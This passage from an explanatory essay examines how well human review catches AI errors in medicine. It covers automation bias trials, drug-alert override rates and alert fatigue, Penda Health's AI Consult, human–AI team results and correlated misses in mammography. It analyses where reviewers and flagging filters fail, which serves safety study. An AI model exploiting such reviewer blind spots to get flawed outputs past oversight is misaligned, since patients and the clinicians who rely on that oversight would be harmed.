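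The planted errors were far too common to reflect clinical use. The advice was wrong on 12 of the 40 test mammograms, on two of eight X-rays, and on half of the patients for physicians in the flawed-advice group of Qazi and colleagues' trial. The best models in the NOHARM benchmark made severe errors in about 3% of cases. Frequent mistakes give reviewers reason to become suspicious, so reviewers in a clinic, who may go days without seeing one, could well miss a larger share. Vicente and Matute's first experiment gives some support to this. Participants who knew nothing about the AI's accuracy made more errors in the second half of the assisted pictures than in the first, even though the AI was wrong on one picture in six. Its many correct answers apparently influenced them more than its mistakes did.

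The researchers' choice of errors may have the opposite effect. Two of the X-rays in Gaube and colleagues' experiment showed disease in places that readers are known to overlook, and wrong advice was especially harmful in those cases. If a model's everyday mistakes are easier to spot than the ones researchers pick, *m* would be lower in a clinic than in the experiment.

Invented patients can't come to harm, so participants may take less care than they would at work, which would make the measured *m* too high. They also can't question the patient or consult a colleague. But Qazi and colleagues gave their physicians an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, with no other work to do. A doctor clearing an inbox between appointments has much less time, which would make the measured *m* too low.

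People who know they are in a study may also expect a trick. Lyell and colleagues told their students that they were evaluating a system still under development, whose alerts were sometimes wrong. This should have made the students more watchful than a junior doctor on an ordinary ward, and so lowered *m*. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study had less reason to be suspicious because they had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row.

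*Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms from real care that a computer had misread as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in about a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with drugs to control the heart's rhythm or prevent clots. An *m* of about 25% is lower than in most of the experiments, but the clinicians could check the tracing themselves, which is much quicker than checking a page of advice for a missing sentence.

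## What override rates and alert fatigue show

The clinicians in those experiments accepted too much machine advice, but in daily work clinicians override most drug alerts. Researchers have counted these overrides since at least 2000, though the counts are hard to interpret as evidence about human oversight of AI.

### Who is checking whom

A drug alert appears when a doctor orders a medicine electronically and the software finds a possible problem, such as a recorded allergy or a dangerous interaction with another drug. The doctor can change the order or override the alert, keeping the order despite the warning. The override rate is the share of alerts that people override.

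Drug-alert software checks the doctor's decisions, but when an AI drafts a reply to a patient, the doctor checks the AI's work. A doctor who overrides 90% of drug alerts may be ignoring warnings, whereas one who rejects 90% of an AI's drafts is at least not approving them automatically, though the high rejection rate may just mean the drafts are bad.

Even for drafts, the override rate doesn't show whether the doctor rejected the harmful ones. Suppose that 5% of a model's drafts are harmful and that two doctors each have an override rate of 5%. One rejects exactly the harmful drafts and has a miss rate of zero. The other rejects drafts at random, catches only one harmful draft in 20 and has a miss rate of 95%.

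Research on alerts still bears on oversight, because an organisation that can't have a person read everything its AI produces may use software to flag doubtful outputs and send only those to a reviewer. A reviewer who gets a hundred flags a day, nearly all for outputs that turn out to be harmless, is in much the same position as a doctor facing drug alerts.

### How many alerts clinicians override

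*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that clinicians' average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. A separate review of 34 studies found a range of 55% to 98% for drug interaction alerts alone. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled the published rates for interaction alerts and got an override rate of 79.8%.

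Some of the spread in override rates comes from how researchers count. The lowest figure in the 2020 review, 46.2%, is for a teaching hospital that Nanji and colleagues studied over three years. But Nanji and colleagues put the rate at 73.3% for allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts together, so the rate apparently depends a great deal on which alerts researchers include.

Computer logs can also miss overrides. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found that many physicians who seemed to accept an alert later prescribed the same thing again. The study counted an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override, whereas a simple log of clicks would have recorded the alert as accepted.

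Doctors seem to override alerts selectively. In the emergency department studied in *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, physicians overrode 63.8% of 102,887 alerts, but the rate was 57% for the sickest patients and 69% for the least sick. Physicians may have considered alerts more carefully for sicker patients, or those patients' alerts may have been more relevant.

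### Same rate, different mistakes

Somebody has to read the patient's record to find out whether an override was a mistake, because the doctor often has information that the software lacks. For instance, the patient may have taken the drug without trouble since the supposed allergic reaction.

Nanji and colleagues studied how often overrides of alerts were appropriate in outpatient care. From 2009 to 2011, prescribers received 157,483 alerts on about two million orders and overrode 52.6% of the alerts. The researchers wrote criteria for each type of alert, checked 600 overrides against the patients' charts, and judged about 53% of those overrides appropriate.

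That average combines types of alert with very different rates. For each type, the table applies the study's rates, as listed by Poly and colleagues, to 100 alerts.

| Per 100 alerts about | Overridden | Appropriately | Inappropriately |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient's allergy | 77 | 71 | 6 |
| A patient's kidney function | 78 | 9 | 69 |
| A drug interaction | 60 | 7 | 53 |

Prescribers overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but inappropriate overrides were 11 times as common for the kidney alerts. They overrode interaction alerts less often than allergy alerts, but far more of those overrides were inappropriate.

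These figures also allow a rough estimate of vigilance, meaning how often prescribers heeded valid alerts. The estimate assumes that every alert they accepted was valid. Of every 100 allergy alerts, they accepted about 23 and wrongly overrode 6, so they ignored about a fifth of the valid ones. Of every 100 kidney function alerts, they accepted 22 and wrongly overrode 69, so they ignored about three quarters of the valid ones. If some of the accepted alerts weren't valid, both shares would be higher. The raw override rates, 77% for allergy alerts and 78% for kidney function alerts, don't reflect this difference.

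A very high override rate can go with fewer mistakes. In an intensive care study that Poly and colleagues include, clinicians overrode 97.1% of kidney alerts, and reviewers judged 87.5% of those overrides appropriate. That leaves about 12 inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts, compared with 69 in Nanji and colleagues' study of outpatients, where the override rate was lower. Half of the overridden kidney alerts in intensive care concerned electrolytes such as potassium, and the researchers considered those alerts clinically insignificant.

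In the same units, possible or definite drug injuries followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. Nearly all of these were only possible drug injuries, meaning the patient's underlying illness might have caused the harm instead.

Averages over many doctors can also mislead. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports that 584 prescribers overrode 78.2% of kidney alerts. Forty of them received almost half of the alerts and overrode 90.5% of those they received. The researchers found 29.4% of a sample of 289 overrides appropriate. A hospital with this pattern might do more good by talking to the few prescribers who get the most alerts than by redesigning the alert for everyone.

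Studies differ in the standard they use to judge whether an override is appropriate. Nanji and colleagues judged only 12% of the interaction overrides in their sample appropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers the same kind of alert in primary care over the same three years and reports almost the same override rate (60%), but it classes 68.2% of 496 overrides as appropriate. Pairs of judges within the studies in the 2020 review agreed closely, with kappas of 0.79 to 0.97, so careless judging is unlikely to explain the gap. The criteria and the choice of cases probably account for more of it. Across the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, and only five of the 44 studies looked at what happened to patients.

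The reasons doctors give for overriding alerts don't settle the matter either. One of the most common is "will monitor", which a doctor can select whether or not anyone then monitors the patient.

### What alert fatigue is

People usually blame high override rates on alert fatigue, a lasting fall in response to alerts after exposure to many of them. But a single override rate can't show that responses have fallen. If doctors at a clinic have dismissed 90% of alerts since the day it installed the software, they may be attentive and dismissing the alerts because they are poor.

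Ray, Wilson and colleagues looked for a better measure of alert fatigue in 22 systematic reviews (*Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, 2026). Only one review had an operational definition, a rule for deciding whether fatigue is present. It used the number of alerts as a stand-in, which measures the supposed cause of fatigue instead of fatigue itself. Ten reviews reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

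Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a statistically significant, sustained drop in the rate of appropriate responses from a baseline, after allowing for other influences. Dismissing a useless alert counts as an appropriate response. If doctors at a clinic handle 80% of alerts correctly in January but only 60% from June onwards, with the same staff and similar patients, the clinic has evidence of fatigue, which it couldn't have without recording the January figure.

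Nobody has validated this measure yet, as Ray and colleagues acknowledge. It also takes a lot of work, because someone has to judge the responses case by case, month after month. But it would distinguish fatigue from the more ordinary problem of doctors misjudging one kind of alert. Ray and colleagues note that tired doctors should override all kinds of alerts at similar rates. The outpatient prescribers studied by Nanji and colleagues overrode 24% of one kind and 85% of another, which looks more like selective and sometimes bad judgment.

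### Volume, repetition and irrelevance

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for fatigue. One is overload, in which people get so much information that they can't pick out what matters. The other is desensitization, in which people stop noticing an alert because they have seen it so often.

The study used three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York City. The records included about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and diabetes tests, and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, and that rate could hardly fall further, so the clearest results concern reminders.

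Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they got per visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient in the same year. About a quarter of reminders were repeats. After overriding a drug alert for a patient, clinicians overrode 99.9% of its repeats.

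A 30% drop in acceptance can cancel the benefit of an extra reminder. Suppose a clinician gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, which is 60 accepted reminders per 100 visits. If a fourth reminder lowers acceptance to 14%, the clinician accepts only 56. With a fifth, acceptance falls to 9.8% and the total to 49. Adding a reminder to a crowded screen could therefore reduce the recommended care that patients get.

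This calculation assumes that the extra reminders cause the drop. Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians but didn't add or remove reminders, so clinicians with more reminders might differ in other ways. Sicker patients tend to set off more reminders, although the analysis adjusted for how many illnesses patients had. The records also don't show which reminders clinicians should have accepted. There were more than a million alerts, too many to read, so Ancker and colleagues treated repeats as a rough sign of low value.

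The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and the passage of time generally did not either. Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders, and acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one. That reminder was about flu vaccination for older patients, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. Six reminders are a small sample, however, and Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

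Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* also complained about the relevance and timing of alerts, some of which appeared as soon as they opened a patient's chart for another purpose. Some said that poor alerts caused them less fatigue because they had stopped relying on those alerts. A survey of doctors' alert fatigue could therefore find the least fatigue where doctors have stopped relying on the system altogether.

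### When the computer blocks the order

A hospital can make warnings harder for doctors to ignore. Strom and colleagues tried this in a randomised trial that began in August 2006 with nearly 2,000 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals.

The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Strom told Penn Medicine that this was one of the very few drug interactions "shown to matter", so the alert was unusually relevant.

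In the test group, the computer blocked a clinician's order for one drug if the patient was already taking the other. The clinician could get around the block by phoning the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia (Strom and Schinnar, 2011, *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects*). In the comparison group, the hospital followed its existing practice of letting the order go ahead and having a pharmacist phone the clinician about the danger.

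The block worked in the sense that the researchers had in mind. After 57.2% of the alerts in the test group, the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. The figure for the comparison group was 13.5%. (The ten-minute limit may flatter the block a little, since a pharmacist's call could change an order later than that.)

But four patients in the test group got a drug they needed late or not at all. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient never got it as a preventive treatment. Two others had their warfarin delayed, one by a day and one by three. The four patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the ethics board considered the delays serious enough to stop the trial early. The board had at first been so sure the block would help that it questioned whether running the trial was ethical.

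Alerts in the test group involved 52 patients. If those 52 included all four affected patients, the block interfered with necessary treatment for about one in 13. Strom and Schinnar say it isn't clear whether the benefits outweighed these harms, because nobody had reviewed the records of patients who received both drugs to see how many had bled.

An approval step for AI outputs can fail in the same way. If rejecting a recommendation requires a phone call and a written justification, people will reject fewer of them and accept some they should reject. The override rate will fall, and a manager may mistake that for an improvement.

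The block also became less effective after the first three months. The share of desired responses declined steadily, though it stayed above that of the comparison group until the end.

### Removing the useless alerts

Most hospitals that try to reduce alert fatigue do it by sending fewer alerts. According to O'Sullivan and colleagues, common methods include keeping only the more severe warnings and using the patient's test results to decide when to warn.

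Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where the override rate among pharmacists fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant alerts. The rate could have fallen this much even if the pharmacists became no more attentive. Suppose they got 1,000 alerts and accepted 70, for an override rate of 93%. If the hospital then removed 500 alerts that everyone ignored, the pharmacists would accept the same 70 out of 500, for an override rate of 86%. Their behaviour would not have changed and no patient would be safer, though the pharmacists would have saved some time.

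In 2015, by contrast, the hospital in the intensive care study replaced its own record system, whose alerts it had refined over the years, with a commercial one. The number of alerts rose about fivefold, and clinicians overrode some kinds much more often. Here, too, the higher override rate may be due more to the new alerts than to the clinicians.

Removing alerts has a downside if some of them were valid. Ray and colleagues warn that making an alert more selective could leave dangerous gaps, especially where doctors had misjudged the alert rather than grown tired of it. They suggest that explaining the danger more clearly might do more good in that case.

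### An AI safety net in Nairobi

Older alerts follow fixed rules, but a language model can read the whole note and warn about almost anything. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, built AI Consult, which uses a language model this way. Most of its users are clinical officers, who see patients on their own after three years of training and a one-year internship.

OpenAI's GPT-4o reads the record at several points in each visit and returns a colour. Green means no concern. Yellow shows a bell that the clinician may open or ignore, and red opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold, but she got a yellow alert to check his heart because it was beating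 fast. She heard a whoosh through the stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

Penda spent months deciding what should trigger a red warning. In early tests, the tool gave one whenever a patient's history was incomplete by its standards, which produced too many warnings for clinicians to act on. Acknowledging a warning could also make the model check the next part of the note before the clinician had finished writing it, which set off another warning. Penda relaxed the standard for histories and fixed this loop, but the tool still gave a red warning when vital signs were missing.

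*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. For the other half, the tool ran in "shadow mode", recording its warnings without showing them. Physicians who didn't know which group a visit came from then rated a sample of 5,666 visits.

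Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool prevented one diagnostic error in about every 18 visits and one treatment error in about every 14. The physicians rated written records, so part of the gain could come from better notes. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

The tool wasn't effective at first. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that at least one part of the visit was still red at its last check. In the first month, this share was only slightly lower among clinicians who saw the warnings than among those who didn't. Penda found most red warnings sound when it reviewed them, so clinicians were not acting on good advice.

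A clinician may fill in a missing blood pressure reading later in the visit without any prompting. If Penda had not had a comparison group in shadow mode, it would have credited the tool with that correction. Few hospitals have such a comparison for their drug alerts, so they can't tell how many of the "accepted" alerts changed anything.

Penda then sent experienced colleagues to coach the clinicians, showed them real cases in which a warning had helped, and told each clinician how their left-in-red rate compared with other people's. The rate fell substantially. Clinicians also set off fewer warnings to begin with, as the share of visits with an initial red fell from 45% to 35% over the study. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians were learning to avoid the problems in advance, but clinicians may partly have learned to write notes that the software wouldn't flag. Either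 way, the fall is the opposite of what alert fatigue would predict, although 11 weeks is a short time to look for fatigue.

Ranking clinicians by how often they clear red warnings gives a worse score to those who correctly reject a bad warning. A later trial of the same tool, reported in Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues' *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), gives an idea of how often that could happen. Experts examined the advice in 1,000 red alerts and rated it definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918, neutral in 40, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians who followed every red warning to keep their score up would also follow the advice in those 42.

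The clinicians in this trial, who had no extra incentives to comply, followed the advice fully in 19.5% of 1,000 decisions, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The override rate is 23% if following part of the advice counts as accepting it and 81% if it counts as overriding it, and both definitions are defensible.

The experts considered only 28.4% of the clinicians' decisions justified. Clinicians rejected the advice completely in 232 cases, so they had followed some or all of it in at least 484 of the 716 unjustified decisions. Simple logs of accepted and overridden alerts would not capture this kind of failure, which was the most common.

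The tool improved the quality of the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans in this trial too, but patients did about equally well with and without it. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others, and the difference was not significant after statistical adjustment. With so few failures, the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

### Ignoring alerts and trusting advice

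Doctors click past most drug alerts, yet the radiologists and physicians in the automation bias experiments often followed wrong advice. The same habits can produce both results, so the results don't necessarily mean that doctors distrust one kind of software and trust another.

In each case, the error comes from doing the least work instead of checking, which can produce either a high or a low override rate. A doctor who dismisses alerts unread keeps each order as it stands and has a high rate, while one who approves drafts unread sends whatever the model wrote and has a low rate.

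Experience reinforces both the habit of ignoring alerts and the habit of approving drafts. Ancker and colleagues suggest that clinicians may respond to alerts about as often as responding has proved useful in the past, which psychologists call probability matching. If only 5% of alerts matter, a doctor who ignores them all is right 95% of the time, as is a doctor who approves every draft when 95% are sound. The few cases where the doctor is wrong may be the ones that injure someone, and the doctor may never hear about them.

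The students in Lyell and colleagues' study, who had not used the invented system for long, usually heeded its false alarms. The clinicians in New York, who typically received about 1,000 drug alerts a year, accepted almost none. The two groups differ in many ways, but the contrast fits the idea that people learn to ignore alerts.

Timing probably contributes too. Penda at first considered checking visits only when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but found that by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and was uncomfortable changing it. To follow an alert, a doctor has to change a decision already made, whereas a draft reply appears before the doctor has decided anything, so the doctor's first idea of what to say may come from the model.

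When an organisation flags AI outputs for human review, its reviewers may learn both to dismiss the flags, because most are false alarms, and to trust everything without a flag. This affects the choice of filter. In a made-up example, a model writes 10,000 drafts, of which 100 are harmful, and the organisation can choose between a filter that flags many drafts and one that flags few.

| | Broad filter | Narrow filter |
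|---|---|---|
| Drafts flagged | 1,800 | 120 |
| Harmful drafts among them | 90 | 60 |
| Share of those that reviewers stop | 30% | 80% |
| Harmful drafts stopped | 27 | 48 |

In a test of the filters alone, the broad one finds 90 harmful drafts and the narrow one finds 60. But only one in 20 of the broad filter's flags is right, compared with one in two for the narrow filter, and the example assumes that reviewers therefore stop a smaller share of the harmful drafts it flags. The miss rate, including harmful drafts that reviewers never see, is 73% with the broad filter and 52% with the narrow one. If reviewers stopped 80% of the harmful drafts flagged by either filter, the broad filter would be better, with a miss rate of 28%. The organisation can't choose correctly until it knows how its reviewers respond to a long list of mostly false alarms.

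## Is the team safer than the model or the clinician alone?

Penda Health's clinicians made fewer errors with their AI tool than without it. Such results are evidence that AI makes the human safer, though people often cite them as evidence that a human in the loop makes AI safe. To find out whether the human makes the AI safer, researchers have to compare the team with the AI alone.

### Three comparisons

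Suppose that clinicians working alone write 60 harmful treatment plans per 1,000, a model alone writes 30, and clinicians using the model write 40.

| Comparison | Result in this example | What it tells a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Team against clinician alone | 20 fewer harmful plans | Whether the AI improves on existing care |
| Team against model alone | 10 more harmful plans | Whether the clinician lowers the model's risk |
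| Team against the better of the two | 10 more harmful plans | Whether combining them is worthwhile |

An assessor who judges the whole system would report 40, and a hospital would compare that with the 60 it has now. An assessor who credits human review only where it works must compare the team with the model alone. In this example, that assessor would give the clinicians no credit, even though the hospital's patients are better off than before. An assessor who reports only *e* would report 30 and needs no trial of the team. But calling 30 a worst case implies that the team does no worse than the model alone, which is false here because the team's figure is 40.

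Comparing the team with the better of the model and the clinician working alone matters to someone who can choose any of the three arrangements. Many hospitals don't have that choice, because they can't let a model treat patients by itself.

### Physicians with GPT-5.4

In April 2026 Wu and colleagues ran a randomised trial that allows all three comparisons on the same cases from the NOHARM benchmark. They recruited 101 board-certified physicians in the United States, nearly all in internal, family or emergency medicine. Each physician wrote plans for six patients: two using internet search and reference works but no AI, two with a chat window to GPT-5.4, and two with any resources they chose, including AI products. This produced 606 plans, 202 in each arm. Because every physician worked in all three arms, differences in skill between physicians largely cancel out.

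The plans were graded the same way as the models' answers. In the main score, a severe error counts 24 times as much as a mild one.

Physicians scored higher in both arms that allowed AI than in the arm without it. But the gains were modest, and physicians with AI still scored below the leading models on their own.

Many physicians hardly used the AI. In the 222 cases where a physician wrote to the assistant, they sent an average of 1.8 messages, and those who wrote more did no better. The score gap between physicians who used AI and those who didn't was wider than the gap between the study's arms, but that comparison isn't randomised, and better physicians may have been keener to use AI.

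Judging by the transcripts, another cause is that physicians often left GPT-5.4's appropriate recommendations out of their plans. Wu and colleagues calculated that if the physicians had kept their own plans and added all of the AI's recommendations, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the physicians' actual plans and GPT-5.4's advice in the same conversations.

A physician who pasted in all of the AI's advice would therefore have scored higher than one who selected from it. On this scoring, the physicians helped by adding appropriate steps that the AI had missed, but they lost more than they gained by selecting from its advice, which is what human reviewers of AI are usually asked to do.

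The calculation may overstate the benefit of combining plans. Most severe errors in NOHARM are omissions, so joining two lists tends to raise the score. The raters ignored cost and inconvenience, so a long list of tests of doubtful value loses few points. The combined plans also beat only the answers these physicians got from GPT-5.4, and a better prompt might have produced a better answer.

The gap between physicians and models may be partly an artefact too. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might provide without writing them down. The specialists also built the marking scheme from options that language models had proposed, which could favour the kinds of action that language models recommend. But Wu and colleagues gave the physicians and the models nearly the same instructions, so the physicians had been asked for a complete plan.

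An average score can also improve without any change in the most serious errors. In *Better Together* (2025), the Boston hospital BIDMC reported on an earlier trial of physicians with a chatbot. Graders saw potential for mild to moderate harm in 3.7% of the answers from physicians with the chatbot and 5.3% of those from physicians with conventional resources, but ratings of severe harm were nearly identical. According to BIDMC, the physicians with the chatbot scored about as well as the chatbot alone, so the trial provides little evidence that the physicians made the chatbot's advice better or worse overall.

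### Hundreds of other experiments

The pattern in NOHARM is common outside medicine. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, teams did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large gain, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations.

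The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The team beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but did worse than the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe used the same set-up for different tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time in both of these:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
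| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, human review works best when the reviewer knows more than the model, and it will become less useful as models overtake reviewers. This would be a problem for hospitals, because they have the most to gain from a model that knows more than their doctors.

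The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so hardly any of them involved a modern language model. In most of the tasks, people chose from a fixed set of answers. In the minority where people created something, such as a text or an image, the teams did slightly better than the better of the person or the AI alone, although the gain could be due to chance. Editing a draft reply is arguably closer to these creative tasks.

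An October 2026 update covers only generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find studies, read them and extract 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Teams beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. These results are similar to the older ones even though the two sets of studies hardly overlap. But only 171 of the comparisons included the AI alone, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work.

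Both reviews are slightly unfair to the team because they compare it with whichever of the two did better in that experiment, and when the results are close, the better performer has often been a little lucky. A hospital also has to choose before it knows which will do better. More importantly for safety, the reviews pool measures of speed, accuracy and quality. A team could be less accurate on average than the AI and still prevent a rare fatal mistake.

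### Breast screening in Sweden

These experiments mostly used test cases, but the MASAI trial changed how a Swedish screening programme read real women's mammograms and then followed the women to see who developed cancer.

From April 2021 to December 2022, researchers in a Swedish trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or AI-supported screening. In the AI arm, a system first sorted the examinations, sending some to one radiologist and others to two, and marked suspicious areas for them. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports the trial's earlier results, in which AI-supported screening cut radiologists' reading work by 44% and detected 29% more cancers.

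One way to test whether screening has become safer is to count interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening result and before the next round. This is a better test than counting the cancers found at screening, since some of those might never have caused trouble. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI arm and 1.76 in the other, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

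The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new arrangement if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they narrowly could. The trial doesn't establish that the AI reduces these later diagnoses, because its result is also compatible with no reduction or a small increase. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless says that the AI "reduces" them by 12%.

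Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI arm and 73.8% in the other arm, with the same rate of false alarms. Combining these percentages with the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives about 76 more cancers found at screening in the AI arm, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have appeared within the two years if screening had missed them. Some may have been slow-growing tumours that would have mattered later.

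MASAI is about the best evidence that an assessor who judges the whole system could have. It covers real workloads, real patients and the injury that screening is meant to prevent. But it compares the team only with radiologists working without AI. The AI read no mammograms alone, so the trial can't show how much the radiologists reduced the AI's errors, and an assessor can't use it to work out *m*.

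An AI won't necessarily help a radiologist. Computer-aided detection, an older generation of software, also marked suspicious areas on mammograms. *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms* cites a study of 323,973 women screened between 2003 and 2009, in which radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with that software and 87.3% without it.

### When both miss the same case

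Multiplying the error rates of a machine and a clinician gives a sound estimate of the team's error rate only if their mistakes are unrelated. If a machine misses 10% of cancers and a radiologist misses 20%, multiplication suggests that both miss only 2%. The true figure is probably higher, because some cancers, such as a faint tumour in dense tissue, are hard for both of them to detect.

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, set out the correction. If each works without influence from the other:

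chance that both miss = (machine's miss rate × reader's miss rate) + covariance

The covariance measures whether the same cases are hard for both the model and the clinician. It is positive if they are, and zero if a case's difficulty for one is unrelated to its difficulty for the other. Ideally it would be negative, because each would then do well on the cases that are hard for the other.

Strigini and colleagues illustrate the problem with invented but realistic figures for a reader who uses such a machine. Applied to 1,000 women with cancer, they give:

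| | Easy cases | Difficult cases | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Machine misses | 63 | 41 | 104 |
| Reader misses, with the machine's help | 129 | 60 | 189 |
| Both miss | 11 | 37 | 48 |

Multiplying the two overall miss rates, 10.4% and 18.9%, predicts about 20 cancers missed by both the machine and the reader. The actual number is 48. About half of the difference is due to cases that are difficult for both. The other half is due to the reader doing worse, even among cases of the same kind, when the machine has missed the cancer, perhaps because the lack of a flag misleads the reader.

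This also affects which improvements are worth making. If engineers cut the model's misses on easy cases to a tenth, the reader's total misses fall only from 189 to 187. The same improvement on difficult cases lowers the total to 171, even though there are far fewer of them. A developer who raises the model's average score without considering which cases improve might do almost nothing for patients.

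The formula *e·m* is correct because the miss rate *m* covers only outputs that the model got wrong. It is a mistake to substitute doctors' general error rate for *m*, or their miss rate on errors that researchers invented. If a model tends to go wrong on cases that doctors also find hard, both substitutes will make review seem more effective than it is.

*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) tested whether this happens with real readers. Twenty readers used the software on 60 sets of mammograms, 30 of which showed cancer. The researchers chose the cases so that the software missed 20 of the cancers. Another 19 readers saw the same films without the software. The table gives the share of readings in which the readers correctly called the woman back for tests.

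| What the software did with the cancer | Readers without the software | Readers with the software |
|---|---|---|
| Marked it | 90% | 81% |
| Marked only other places | 66% | 53% |
| Marked nothing | 46% | 21% |

The readers in the middle column never saw the software's marks, so the marks can't have influenced them. They still did much worse on the cancers that the software had missed, which shows that the same cases were hard for both people and software. The drop from 46% to 21% suggests that readers who used the software missed more of these cancers because it hadn't marked them.

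Six of the cancers may have been invisible on the films. Excluding them, the figures for unmarked cancers are 54% and 33%, so the gap remains. The researchers couldn't assign readers to the two groups at random because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's surprising results.

The software may also affect stronger and weaker readers differently. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed an earlier trial that had found no average effect when 50 readers each saw 180 cases with and without the software. In the reanalysis, the 44 weaker readers caught 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers with the software, while the six best readers caught 14.5 percentage points fewer of the difficult ones.

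If that is right, a hospital can't protect itself just by choosing its best people as reviewers. This seems to conflict with the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which the most experienced radiologists were best at resisting wrong advice. But experience isn't the same as skill, and the finding is based on six readers, whom the researchers selected after looking at the data.

People and AI sometimes miss different things. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of data-analysis projects over four semesters. The AI reviewers independently found fewer than 40% of the weaknesses that people had confirmed, but they found serious bugs in the code that the human reviewers, who seldom ran it, had missed. In NOHARM, the physicians thought of things that GPT-5.4 hadn't. A person who looks at different evidence than the model did is more likely to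 catch its mistakes than one who reads the same text and asks whether it sounds right.

A second AI may be a poor substitute for a human reviewer because AI systems can fail on the same cases. *ClinEdge* (2026) gave 32 difficult clinical cases to seven AI systems, and all seven failed on 11 of them. On one hip X-ray, every system missed the same second fracture. Pairs of systems agreed on 74.4% of verdicts, compared with the 66.8% expected if their failures were unrelated. However, Wu and colleagues found that a model improved answers more when it reviewed another model's work than when it reviewed its own, so models' failures overlap only partly.

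### When errors become rare

When a model makes fewer errors, its reviewers may also catch a smaller share of them. In the earlier example, 71 of 1,000 drafts were risky, and doctors missed two thirds of those. Suppose a new model halves *e* to 3.55%.

| Per 1,000 drafts | Old model | New model, same vigilance | New model, less vigilance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky drafts | 71 | 35.5 | 35.5 |
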